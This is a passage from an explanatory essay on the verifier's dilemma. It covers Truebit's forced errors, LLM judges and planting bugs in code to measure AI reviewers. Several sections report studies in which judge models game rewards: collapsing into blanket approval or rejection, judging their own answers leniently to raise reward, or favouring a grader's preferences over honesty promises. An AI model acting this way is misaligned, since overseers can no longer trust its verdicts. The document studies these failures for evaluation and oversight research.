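Kalodner and colleagues show that a verifier can also drive out rivals to make more money. Halving the payout makes false identities unprofitable on any one task, but the same verifiers compete repeatedly. Suppose J is $5,000, a check costs $1 and, for simplicity, the generator doesn't claim a share. Two verifiers would each earn $1.25 per check on average, a profit of 25 cents. If one of them always challenges under two names, the other's income falls to about 42 cents per check, so it leaves. The remaining verifier then earns $2.50 per check, a profit of $1.50. It would earn even more with a single identity, but the rival would then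 have a reason to return.

Their theorem shows that every reward rule that makes false identities unprofitable on a single task has, in repeated play, an equilibrium with only one active verifier. This doesn't imply that verifiers will reach that equilibrium, since repeated games have many. But if they do, the remaining verifier can let a false answer through because nobody else is checking.

One possible defence is to add so many dummy tasks that no single verifier can cover them all. Kalodner and colleagues doubt that anyone could make the dummies indistinguishable from real tasks. The dummies would also have to pay rewards, and in the group's simulations that cost rises in proportion to the computing power of a single verifier.

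Teutsch and colleagues propose choosing verifiers at random from those with deposits and splitting a predictable payment equally among them. An attacker can't shrink that payment by adding identities, though the extra identities improve the attacker's chances of being chosen. Because this scheme pays verifiers even when they find no errors, each must commit to its own solution before seeing anyone else's. Teutsch and colleagues would keep the original scheme alongside this one and require tasks to pass both.

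### Irregular income

A verifier who checks a thousand tasks has a 37% chance of meeting no forced error, and after three thousand tasks the chance is still 5%. Reitwießner came to see this as the main drawback of the design he had helped create. Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, argue that people usually prefer a steady income to a risky one, even if the risky one pays more on average. Verifiers would therefore form pools to share their jackpots. Members might agree not to challenge one another, so a wrong answer from one of them could go unreported.

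Koch and Reitwießner would drop forced errors and jackpots. They would instead hire at least two generators for each task, pay them equally and require each to prove that it had done the computation independently. They concede that any pools that still formed might be more dangerous in their version, and they think only observation can show which design is better. A version of Truebit runs on Ethereum's main network, according to Truebit's *FAQ*, but both sides argue from theory, not from records of how verifiers behaved.

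Forcing errors more often would make verifiers' income steadier but would also make another attack easier. Teutsch and colleagues consider a customer whose tasks use private data, so nobody else can check them. The customer submits a task costing $1, then one costing $2, then $4, and so on, secretly acting as both generator and verifier. Because the jackpot grows with the cost of the task, the first forced error more than repays everything spent so far. If one task in ten had a forced error, the customer would have an 88% chance of getting one within 20 tasks. At one in a thousand, the chance would be 2%, and those 20 tasks would cost about $1 million.

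### Planting errors in a rollup

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) considers deliberate mistakes as a remedy for rollups and raises two objections. First, the organisation behind the rollup would presumably make the mistakes through its own computers, and verifiers might learn which computers those were and check only their claims. Second, somebody would have to pay for the deposits lost each time a verifier caught a planted mistake.

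Truebit largely avoids the first problem because any generator may have to submit a forced error, and a random draw decides this after the generator has committed to its answers. A rollup could copy this only by getting independent generators to make errors on command. An operator that plants all the errors itself has to hide where they come from.

The second problem is that someone must still bear the cost. Truebit spares the generator the loss and charges customers instead, but in a rollup the operator would pay. With Mamageishvili and Felten's figures of $1 per check, a $1 million bond and a $100,000 stake for the verifier, the operator would need to make slightly more than nine false claims per ten million to make checking worthwhile. If the whole bond went to the verifier each time, this would cost the operator about 91 cents per claim. That is less than the cost of a check only because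 the verifier would also be risking its own stake.

### What the design needs

Truebit's remedy depends on seven conditions:

1. **A trusted final referee.** Someone has to settle disputes correctly, or the protocol can't tell a real catch from a false alarm. Ethereum can do this because it has to run only one small step.
2. **One right answer per task.** Verifiers compare hashes, which match only if the answers are identical. If two different answers could both be correct, an honest verifier could lose its deposit for challenging a good one.
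3. **Unpredictable errors.** Verifiers must not be able to recognise a forced error from its source, its timing or its appearance without doing the check. Otherwise they can collect the jackpots and ignore everything else.
4. **Verifiers who respond to money.** The jackpot works by making a check worth its cost, so it has no effect on a verifier that doesn't weigh one against the other. Verifiers must also be able to find errors when they try.
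5. **Costly false challenges.** A verifier that loses nothing by raising a false alarm can win every jackpot by challenging everything.
6. **Replacement of the wrong output.** The customer must receive a correct answer after a forced error, or the remedy adds to the errors it is meant to prevent.
7. **Rewards scaled to difficulty.** A hard check has to pay more than an easy one, or verifiers will neglect the tasks that take the most work to check.

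## Whether an LLM judge can be said to skip a check

Truebit's jackpots work only on a verifier that weighs the cost of a check against what it might earn. The owner of a computer on a blockchain can do that. When a language model judges another model's work, the verifier in this sense could be the finished model as it judges, the training process that shapes its behavior, or the operator who pays for the computing. The verifier's dilemma affects each differently.

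It is also less clear what skipping a check would mean for an LLM judge. A blockchain verifier either reruns a computation or doesn't, but an LLM judge always processes the whole output before it gives a verdict, though it may write a long analysis first or none at all. A reasonable definition is that a judge skips a check when it could have told a right output from a wrong one but gives a verdict that doesn't depend on whether the output is right. By this definition, a judge that approves everything is skipping checks only if it can find errors.

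### A finished model judging one item

Suppose an operator gives a model one proof to grade. The model's input contains only the instructions and that proof, with no record of proofs it graded earlier. Training is over, so the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) no longer change, and it receives no reward for catching an error and no penalty for a long answer. Its chance of flagging this proof is the same whether half of the operator's proofs are wrong or only one in a thousand.

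The dilemma assumes that verifiers do whatever earns them the most, but this judge earns nothing whether or not it checks carefully. Its recall can't fall merely because errors become rarer. In the earlier example, a judge flagged 160 of the 200 errors among 10,000 outputs. If the operator added 90,000 correct outputs and had the judge grade each one in its own context, the error rate would drop from 2% to 0.2%, but the judge would still flag about 160 errors. It would also raise about 4,500 more false alarms. Recall would fall only if the errors became harder to spot, as they tend to when the generator improves.

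The rarity of errors can still influence a trained model through its context. The prompt might state how often the generator makes mistakes. An operator might also check many items in one conversation to save compute, which leaves the model's earlier verdicts in context when it judges the next item. After 50 approvals in a row, the model might treat the next output as probably correct.

People carry their experience from one item to the next, and they miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) attributed the effect to a shift in people's threshold for reporting a target, not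 to a reduced ability to tell targets from other objects. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a better threshold afterwards. Airports use a related method called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they caught them.

### How earlier verdicts affect the next one

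In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a model's earlier verdicts influence its next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. They judged each item both in a fresh context and after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The experiment took 84,088 calls to the models.

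The history of earlier answers changed a model's most common verdict in 15.3% of the comparisons, and in 29.3% of those about code. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty. Verdicts shifted about twice as much on items where the model's verdicts had already varied in a fresh context as on items where they had been consistent.

The paper's text says conversation history pushes models towards "no", but its formula implies the opposite. The formula measures the change in "no" answers for two kinds of history and the change in "yes" answers for the third.

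| Earlier answers | What the formula measures | Change (points) | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | Share of "no" answers | −11.3 | More "yes" |
| Evenly split | Share of "no" answers | −10.1 | More "yes" |
| 90% "yes" | Share of "yes" answers | +5.3 | More "yes" |

Two other results in the paper support this reading. Temkit recorded how likely two small models were to begin their answer with "yes" on the code questions. The probabilities were 13% and 14% in a fresh context, and both were higher after every history tested. The paper also lists five comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected ten times out of ten in a fresh context but approved every time after a mostly-"no" history.

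These models approved more items after a record of many approvals, and even more after a record of many rejections. A judge that estimated the error rate from its own record would flag fewer items after many approvals and more after many rejections. The models' verdicts on clearly bad items hardly changed, so most of the extra approvals went to good and borderline items. About 7% of the answers fitted neither "yes" nor "no", so the size of the effect is uncertain.

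Part of the effect comes from having any prior conversation, even an unrelated one. When Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, the shift on code items fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, separated threshold from discrimination. They used ProcessBench, a set of step-by-step mathematics solutions checked by people. Before some solutions, they showed the model an exchange in which it had audited and then repaired a different solution. For comparison, they used an exchange of the same length about another kind of task.

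The earlier audit lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of three open models and five wordings of the instructions. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also had the models judge 929 wrong solutions. In all 15 combinations, the models had a higher threshold for flagging errors than in a fresh context, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests in 13. Their ability to tell wrong solutions from correct ones did not change detectably in any combination. However, the test was only half as sensitive to changes in this ability as to changes in the threshold, and 13 of the 15 estimates were in the direction of improvement, so a small gain is possible.

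With the main wording, the false-alarm rate of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fell by 3.5 points and its recall fell from 90.1% to 88.5%. In the 10,000-output example, these changes would mean 343 fewer false alarms and three more missed errors. That would usually be a good trade. Mazaheri and Mazaheri read 50 false alarms from another of the models and judged 82% to be plainly mistaken. But the operator would have moved the threshold without meaning to.

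On one model, Ministral-3-14B, an earlier audit that had found an error lowered false alarms more than one that hadn't. Mazaheri and Mazaheri see this as contradicting Temkit's results because they follow the text of Temkit's paper. Under that paper's formula, the two studies agree that a history of judging makes models more lenient and that finding faults can strengthen the effect. But the earlier audit raised false alarms by 1.6 points on a Gemma model, which Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded because it barely responded to changes in framing.

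An operator can prevent all this by judging each item in a fresh context, which Temkit recommends when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. This takes more computing than judging items in batches, but it removes the main way a long run of correct outputs could affect the next verdict.

### Biases that rarity doesn't explain

If trained judges skipped checks because errors are rare, they would lean towards approval, and some do. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge that accepted exactly 96% and caught exactly 25% would be right 90.7% of the time, less than the 92.5% it would get by approving everything.

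The experiment neither trained nor rewarded the judges, so the rarity of errors had no obvious way to affect their verdicts, even though the result resembles the verifier's dilemma in that errors were rare and the judges accepted most of them. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of the 14. Combining judges helped a little, as the group caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback when any four of the 14 could veto a piece of feedback, compared with 19.2% under majority vote.

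Other judges flag far too many correct solutions. In a fresh context, the three models that Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested flagged 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1% of the correct mathematics solutions. Ministral-3-14B, the model with the highest rate, also flagged 96.9% of the wrong solutions. If 2% of 10,000 solutions were wrong, it would catch 194 of the 200 errors and raise almost 6,800 false alarms.

Checking programs written by models also tend to be too strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checkers for tasks that involve using tools or editing code. The checkers accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. GPT-6-astra's checkers had the best overall score, accepting 67% of valid solutions and rejecting 95% of invalid ones.

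Most of the wrongful rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. As with blanket approval, these verdicts did not depend on the solution, but they resulted from a mistake rather than from saving effort. For example, one checker's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model that wrote the checker had never confirmed that a complete valid solution would pass.

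These biases run in opposite directions, and in both cases the judge had no reward that depended on how common errors were. Low recall is therefore poor evidence that a judge has stopped looking for errors. The judge may instead have a lenient threshold or be unable to recognise the errors.

### A model in training

Training does have a running payoff. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program rewards each one, and the training method makes the better-rewarded kinds of answer more likely. If giving the same verdict every time earns the most reward on average, the model can learn to do that, and the habit remains after training ends.

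Suppose a judge receives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, and the developer, to keep answers short, subtracts 0.03 when the judge writes out a full check. Two of every 100 outputs it judges in training are wrong.

| | Perfect check | Blind approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on 98 correct outputs | 95.06 | 98 |
| Reward on 2 wrong outputs | 1.94 | 0 |
| Average reward per output | 0.97 | 0.98 |

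Even a perfect check earns less reward than blind approval. Without the length penalty, it would earn 1, more than blind approval. The break-even error rate is 3%, because each error caught adds 1 to the reward and each check subtracts 0.03. This matches the formula C/(R + L) from the game between generator and verifier, with C = 0.03 and R + L = 1.

Checking becomes worthwhile at a higher output error rate for an imperfect judge than for a perfect one. For the judge in the 10,000-output example, the length penalty raises the break-even error rate from 5.9% to 9.4%.

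A model might also learn to check selectively. Suppose it could quickly identify the most suspicious tenth of the outputs, and that tenth contained 80% of the errors. If it checked those outputs perfectly and approved the rest, it would earn 0.993 on average, more than either policy in the table. Rare errors and a length penalty therefore lead to blanket approval when the model has no quick way to identify where errors are likely, but not always when it has one.

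The argument against a perfect check depends on the penalty for length. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a judge of competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one and no penalty for length. Its answers grew longer during training, and its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 94.5%.

#### Collapses towards rejection

Several groups have seen a judge start giving the same verdict on every output during training. In most of the reported cases, the judge rejected everything because most of the training outputs were wrong.

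*RL Tango* (2025) trained a generator and a verifier together on mathematics. The verifier's reward depended mainly on whether its final verdict was right. Early in training, the generator got most problems wrong, and the verifier soon began calling every solution incorrect.

The remedy was to weight each verdict by the inverse square root of the number of solutions of that kind, correct or wrong, so that verdicts on the rarer kind count more. If 90 solutions in 100 are wrong, each verdict on a correct solution counts three times as much as a verdict on a wrong one, which reduces the imbalance from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. In the worked example with 2% errors, each wrong output would count seven times as much as a correct one. Errors would then carry 12.5% of the total weight, well above the break-even rate of 3%, so checking would be worthwhile.

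In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) saw the same collapse in a verifier trained on a set of solutions, about 75% of which were wrong. The verifier could have been right about 75% of the time by rejecting every solution. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem. *CoVerRL* (2026) reports a similar failure in a small Llama model, which came to reject nearly every solution, right or wrong, when trained without this balance.

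These collapses didn't require a length penalty. A judge that is still bad at checking may score lower than one that always gives the same verdict, even when checking isn't penalized, as the accuracy figures for rare errors showed earlier. The training method can then make the collapse hard to escape. Both *RL Tango* and Yang and colleagues used GRPO, which samples several answers to the same item, compares each reward with the group's average, and reinforces the answers that beat it. Once all the sampled verdicts agree, they all get the same reward for correctness, so nothing pushes the model back towards checking.

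Training a judge on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs may not be enough to make it check them. Shi and Jin warn that a judge can learn to recognise hard problems instead of faulty solutions. If every sampled solution to a hard problem is wrong and every solution to an easy one is right, the judge can earn full reward on both without examining the solutions. Its verdicts would still vary between problems, so looking for a constant verdict wouldn't reveal the shortcut. Shi and Jin therefore removed problems from the training set if their solutions were all right or all wrong, and the resulting judge was more accurate than one trained on all the problems.

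#### Collapses towards approval

Judges have also become too lenient during training, though not, as far as is known, because errors were rare. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow detailed instructions and used the same model to score its answers. The model could therefore raise its reward by writing better answers or by judging them more leniently. Without safeguards, its measured reward improved while its accuracy on an independent test fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, which the paper calls "always-yes collapse". To prevent this, they also trained the model to judge answers with known labels and penalised it for approving too freely.

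The case closest to the verifier's dilemma is in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), which trained two small models to judge Python functions, half of which contained a bug. A model could answer "correct" and receive a fixed reward, b, whether or not the function was correct. It could also answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, but it received the reward for this answer, r, only if a program confirmed the failure.

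For a buggy function, a model therefore had to choose between a certain reward, b, for a false approval and an uncertain reward, r, for finding the bug. Before this training, one of the models gave a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts, so if b is 1, looking for the bug earns it more reward on average only when r is above about 1.36. When r was about 5% below the break-even level, both models learned to approve nearly everything, and by the end they flagged at most 3% of the buggy functions. Neither model learned to do this when r was twice the break-even level, though raising r further has drawbacks.

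Since half of the functions were buggy, the cause of this collapse was the reward and not rarity. But the mathematics suggests how rarity could add to it. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more likely to flag buggy functions when

(success rate × r) / b > 1 + κ

The success rate is the share of attempts that reveal a bug, with more weight on functions where the model still gives both verdicts. The term κ measures how much learning to answer "correct" on correct functions makes the model more likely to give that answer on other functions. It is proportional to the ratio of correct to buggy functions among those that still get both verdicts.

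For these two models, κ started at about 1. With 49 correct functions for every buggy one, and nothing else changed, it would start at nearly 50. The pull fades as the model learns the right verdict for correct functions, so it wouldn't raise the required reward permanently. But the model would shift towards approval much faster early in training, and might stop looking for bugs before the pull had faded. There is good reason to predict that a judge will learn blanket approval because its training data contains few errors, but neither Bottman and Oblomkov nor any of the other training experiments described here tested such a mixture.

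The opposite mixture is also risky. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one of the models only on buggy functions, the share of correct functions it judged correct fell from 80% to zero within 30 training steps.

They also examined whether a collapsed judge loses the ability to find errors, using a logic task in which a model says whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Before the training, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to distinguish statements that followed from those that didn't. They then applied the same classifier to ten models that had collapsed into claiming that statements followed when they didn't, and it still separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. These models fit the definition of skipping well, because the information needed for the right verdict was present but the verdict no longer depended on it. The finding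 comes from one small model and one artificial task, so it may not hold for larger judges.

#### Habits that outlast the reward

Training may also teach a model something more general than always giving the same verdict, such as favoring whatever it believes its grader prefers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on documents that gave opposite accounts of what a grader and another authority, such as the user, preferred, and then compared how the copies behaved. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more often, and some broke promises of honesty when they believed the grader valued finishing the task more.

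This complicates the claim that a finished model has no payoff. A finished judge receives no reward, but it may still act on a belief about what a grader would reward. If it believed that graders favoured quick approvals, it might give them even in a fresh context. The experiment shows that beliefs about rewards can affect a model's behaviour, but not that they make judges check less. It didn't involve judging streams of mostly correct outputs, and released models do go through safety training.

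### The operator who sets the budget

The operator faces the original dilemma most directly, because the operator pays for each check and can decide to stop checking. The operator may decide whether to use a judge at all, how many times to grade each output, or how much reasoning to allow the judge.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from an error that gets through. A check is worth its cost, C, when

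p × recall × L > C + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × F

Suppose a check costs 10 cents, a false alarm costs $1, and the judge has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 2% of outputs are wrong, checking is worth the money when an error that gets through costs more than about $9. If only 0.1% are wrong, that threshold rises to about $187. An operator who sees months of correct outputs may reasonably cut the judge's compute budget, which then lowers its recall.

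The effect of a larger budget varies. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri let two of their models reason before answering, the models produced about 18 times as much text. One model's false-alarm rate fell from 18.5% to 6.3%, and the other's from 23.2% to 5.9%. On 9,800 correct outputs, the first model's improvement would avoid about 1,200 false alarms. Yin and colleagues found almost no benefit when GPT-6-astra put more reasoning effort into writing checkers. Its overall score, on a scale where 100 is perfect, rose by 0.5 points in one software set-up and fell by 1.3 in another. The operator therefore has to measure the effect on their own task, as OpenAI did when it tested its code reviewer with different compute budgets.

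A jackpot can't change this decision when the operator owns the judge, because the operator would be paying itself. But when a customer pays another company to check outputs, that company can save money by using a weaker model or running no check at all, and the customer sees only the verdicts. As in Truebit, the verifier then pays for its own checks and responds to financial incentives.

The operator's problem also differs from the blockchain game in the source of errors. A model that writes faulty code in 2% of its answers usually does so because its ability is limited, and it will keep doing so whether or not anyone reviews the code. Checking doesn't deter these errors, so it is useful only for catching them. As with the accidental mistakes considered earlier, the best policy is to check either all outputs of the same kind or none of them.

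This changes when the generator learns from the judge's verdicts. If the judge approves everything, flawed answers earn as much reward as sound ones and training no longer discourages errors. In the experiment by Dash and colleagues, answers likewise got worse while the judge was lenient. *RL Tango* partly guards against this by also rewarding the generator for reaching the known correct answer.

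Training the generator and judge together also changes the judge's incentives over time. At first, most solutions are wrong, so rejecting everything earns more reward than approving everything. Once the generator solves more than half of its problems, approving everything earns more, and the advantage grows as the generator improves. A fixed correction chosen at the start would then favour the wrong kind of output. *RL Tango* avoids this by updating its weights with every batch of solutions.

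## Planting errors in code

Truebit forces errors because its designers expected real ones to be rare. An operator who uses a language model to review code can plant errors in much the same way, but real faults are often common in code that models write.

### How often code under review is wrong

According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

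If each flagged request had one comment, and every change fixed a real fault, the reviewer would have found faults in about 17% of Codex's requests. This estimate is rough, because some of the changes were probably matters of taste and the reviewer misses some faults. But a judge that approved everything at this stage would often be wrong, and 17% is far above the 5.9% error rate at which the careful judge's flags began to raise its accuracy.

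Reviewers from other companies comment at least as often. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that its Copilot reviewer comments in 71% of reviews. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that its reviewer has findings on 84% of pull requests that change more than 1,000 lines and 31% of those that change fewer than 50.

However, a comment doesn't always point to a fault. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. Of the Copilot comments that developers marked as resolved, only 18% concerned missing or wrongly implemented functionality, while 22% suggested a different approach and 20% concerned documentation. For Codex, 89% of the resolved comments concerned functionality.

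Estimates of how many comments developers accept also vary. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao compared several reviewers for Cursor, which sells Bugbot.

| Reviewer | Marked as resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | Addressed before merging (Zhao) |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% |

One study measured whether developers marked comments as resolved, which they can do without changing any code. The other, by Cursor, used an LLM to decide whether the final code had addressed each comment. Cursor also had an interest in the result.

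Anthropic adds that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. This is weak evidence that the other findings were correct, because developers often ignore comments they disagree with. In the data from Cynthia and colleagues, only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply.

Passing tests doesn't make faults rare either. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who wrote them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, which showed when they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had merged. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current models may do better.

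Errors could still be rare at later stages, such as after several rounds of review, or if the operator counts only severe faults. But even when errors are common, planting some is useful because nobody knows for certain which real changes are faulty. Trębacz and colleagues hired very experienced engineers to assess their reviewer's comments, and even these engineers struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. One member of the team needed an hour to discover that a comment on their own old code, which had seemed wrong, was right. With a planted error, the operator already knows the answer and can measure recall directly.

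### The procedure on a short function

Suppose an online shop charges $5 for shipping, but nothing on orders of $50 or more. All its prices are in whole dollars. A model writes the function below, along with two tests. One test checks that shipping costs $5 on a $20 order, and the other checks that it is free on an $80 order.

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
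```

The operator can turn this into a planted error in six steps:

1. Take a change that passes its tests, before the judge has seen it. The function above passes both.
2. Alter it in one place. Replacing `>=` with `>` makes an order of exactly $50 pay for shipping.
3. Certify the fault with a hidden test that the original passes and the altered version fails. Here the test is that `shipping(50)` returns 0.
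4. Discard alterations that don't change the program's behaviour. Replacing `>= 50` with `> 49` looks like a mistake, but it gives the same result for every whole-dollar total.
5. Send the altered change to the judge by the ordinary route, with the usual author, description and visible tests.
6. Record the verdict, then withdraw the change before anyone can merge it and submit the original instead.

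The table shows why the two visible tests can't replace the hidden one.

| Order total | Original (`>= 50`) | Planted error (`> 50`) | Harmless alteration (`> 49`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (visible test) | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| $49 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| $50 (hidden test) | $0 | $5 | $0 |
| $80 (visible test) | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The planted error has to pass the project's visible automatic tests, because the operator learns nothing about the judge from an error the tests reject. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) solves this by weakening or removing the tests that would expose the bug. That works in an isolated copy of a project, but in an ordinary pull request the judge would see that the change deletes tests. An operator can avoid this by planting errors in new code, which has no older tests to remove.

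The judge also must not be able to find the original code. Wei and colleagues erase the project's version history before another model tries to repair the bug, since the history contains the correct code. A reviewer like OpenAI's, which can search the whole repository and run programs, could easily compare the two versions if both were there.

A flag alone doesn't show that the judge found the planted error, because it may have flagged the function's name or may flag everything. Bottman and Oblomkov, whose buggy functions also came from changing code in one place, used a program to run both versions on the input their model gave with each bug report. The program accepted the report if the original worked and the altered version returned a different result, crashed or ran out of time. For the shipping function, 50 is the only whole-dollar input that would pass this test.

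### Why a fault in code needs a failing test

In Truebit, any value other than the correct answer is an error, but many programs can do the same job correctly. Someone could reverse the order of the conditions in the shipping function, or look up the fee in a table instead, and no line would match the original. Comparing the text of two programs therefore can't show that either is faulty.

A changed function can behave differently from the original without being faulty. On an order of $49.50, the original function charges $5 and the version with `> 49` charges nothing. That would be a bug in a shop that uses cents, but in this shop such an order can't occur. The hidden test has to be based on what the program is supposed to do, not just on a comparison with the original.

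The systems that plant bugs automatically add further conditions:

- Wei and colleagues check that every altered file contributes to the bug. They restore one file at a time and require at least one failing test to pass again.
- *WitnessGym* (2026) gives its bug-planting model a fixed test command, which must fail because of the planted bug and not for some unrelated reason. The model must leave the tests alone, keep the edit small and match the project's style.
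- *CyberForge* (2026) plants security holes in projects that must still compile and pass their unit tests. An agent then writes an attack, and a checker runs it and confirms that the expected error occurs at the expected place in the code and comes from the planted hole.

The method in *CyberForge* is useful because a security hole often leaves normal behaviour unchanged, so hiding it doesn't require weakening any tests. The attack serves as the hidden test.

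A code change may contain a fault before any error is planted in it, even if it passes its tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from a set used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation that the task described.

If planted errors start from changes like these, about one in five will contain a second fault that the operator doesn't know about. A judge that reports only the second fault has found a real bug but missed the planted one. Unknown faults also inflate the measured false-alarm rate, because some flags on supposedly clean changes will be right. The operator can reliably measure only whether the judge found the planted fault.

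### Faults that no test can certify

Some faults that reviewers look for never make a test fail. Suppose the shop meant the $50 limit to apply after discounts, but the shipping function checks the total before discounts. If the request said only "orders of $50 or more", the model could misread it the same way in both the function and its tests, and every test would pass. An operator can't certify this kind of error unless the person making the request wrote down what they wanted precisely enough to test.

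Missing features raise the same difficulty. An operator can delete a feature that has a test, and Wei and colleagues create many of their bugs by deleting code. But if nobody thought to ask for a feature, such as a message telling customers how far they are from free shipping, no test will fail when it is missing.

The procedure misses poor design completely. If the programmer had copied the number 50 into five different files, the shop would work today but would be hard to change later. Step 4 discards this alteration as harmless because the program's behaviour is the same.

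These faults make up a large part of review. In METR's study, maintainers rejected some changes that had passed the tests because they didn't solve the problem, others because they broke other code, and others because their quality was poor. Planted errors can represent the first two kinds of fault but not poor quality. An operator would therefore learn more from high recall on planted errors about a reviewer like Codex, whose accepted comments are mostly about functionality, than about one like Copilot.

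Judges also misread people's intentions. Cynthia and colleagues analysed 470 discussions of unresolved comments, and in 112 of them the developer explained that the code was intentional. In another 67, the comment was incorrect. Trębacz and colleagues also note that their reviewer often has to guess what the developer wanted. Planting more errors doesn't reduce or measure these false alarms.

### If a planted error escapes

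A Truebit customer who receives a forced error later gets a corrected answer. Merged code is harder to take back, because other programmers may build on it and customers may start using it. The operator should therefore withdraw every planted change automatically, whatever the judge decides.

Suppose an operator plants errors in 100 of the 10,000 changes it handles each month, the judge misses 20 of them, and withdrawing a planted error fails once in a thousand times. If the two failures are independent, an undetected planted error would reach the product about once every four years. If 2% of the real changes were faulty and the judge missed the same share of them, it would miss about 40 real errors every month.

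That estimate holds only if withdrawals fail one at a time. A mistake in the planting software could release a whole batch of errors, and a person may not review the code in time to catch them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, though maintainers may have looked at some without commenting. An operator can limit the damage by planting only mild faults in code that goes to customers and keeping planted security holes in isolated copies. In a public repository, attackers could see a planted hole even before the code is merged.

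Planting also has a running cost. Anthropic's reviewer takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 for an average pull request, so reviewing 100 planted changes a month would cost $1,500 to $2,500. If engineers see the judge's comments before the planted changes are withdrawn, they will also spend time on bugs that don't need fixing.

### Inserted bugs as training material

Developers have mostly used inserted bugs to train models, not to monitor deployed judges. An early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to critique code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review.

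One answer contained a function that makes a list of n empty lists. The contractor replaced `[[] for _ in range(n)]` with `[[]] * n`. The result looks the same when printed, but all n entries now refer to a single list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

Contractors also checked their bugs against an existing LLM critic. If the critic found a bug in all three attempts, they were supposed to make the bug harder to find. They then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, partly by whether each mentioned the inserted bug. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

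McAleese and colleagues gave several reasons for inserting bugs. Many unaltered answers have no serious faults, so a critic learns little from them, a problem similar to the verifier's dilemma. The people ranking critiques may also fail to notice what a critic has missed or be unable to check an obscure claim. Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a description of a known bug to compare the critiques with.

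The method worked well for its time. CriticGPT found far more inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse than CriticGPT, both on inserted bugs and on bugs people had previously found in ChatGPT's code. By a simple extrapolation, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much computation in the model's initial training to match CriticGPT without the extra training.

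CriticGPT also found problems in answers that contractors had rated "flawless". People reviewing these answers with its help substantially lowered the ratings of 24% of those in which it reported a problem. In a separate check without CriticGPT, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. However, CriticGPT reported nonexistent problems more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues also acknowledged that inserted bugs differ from natural ones.

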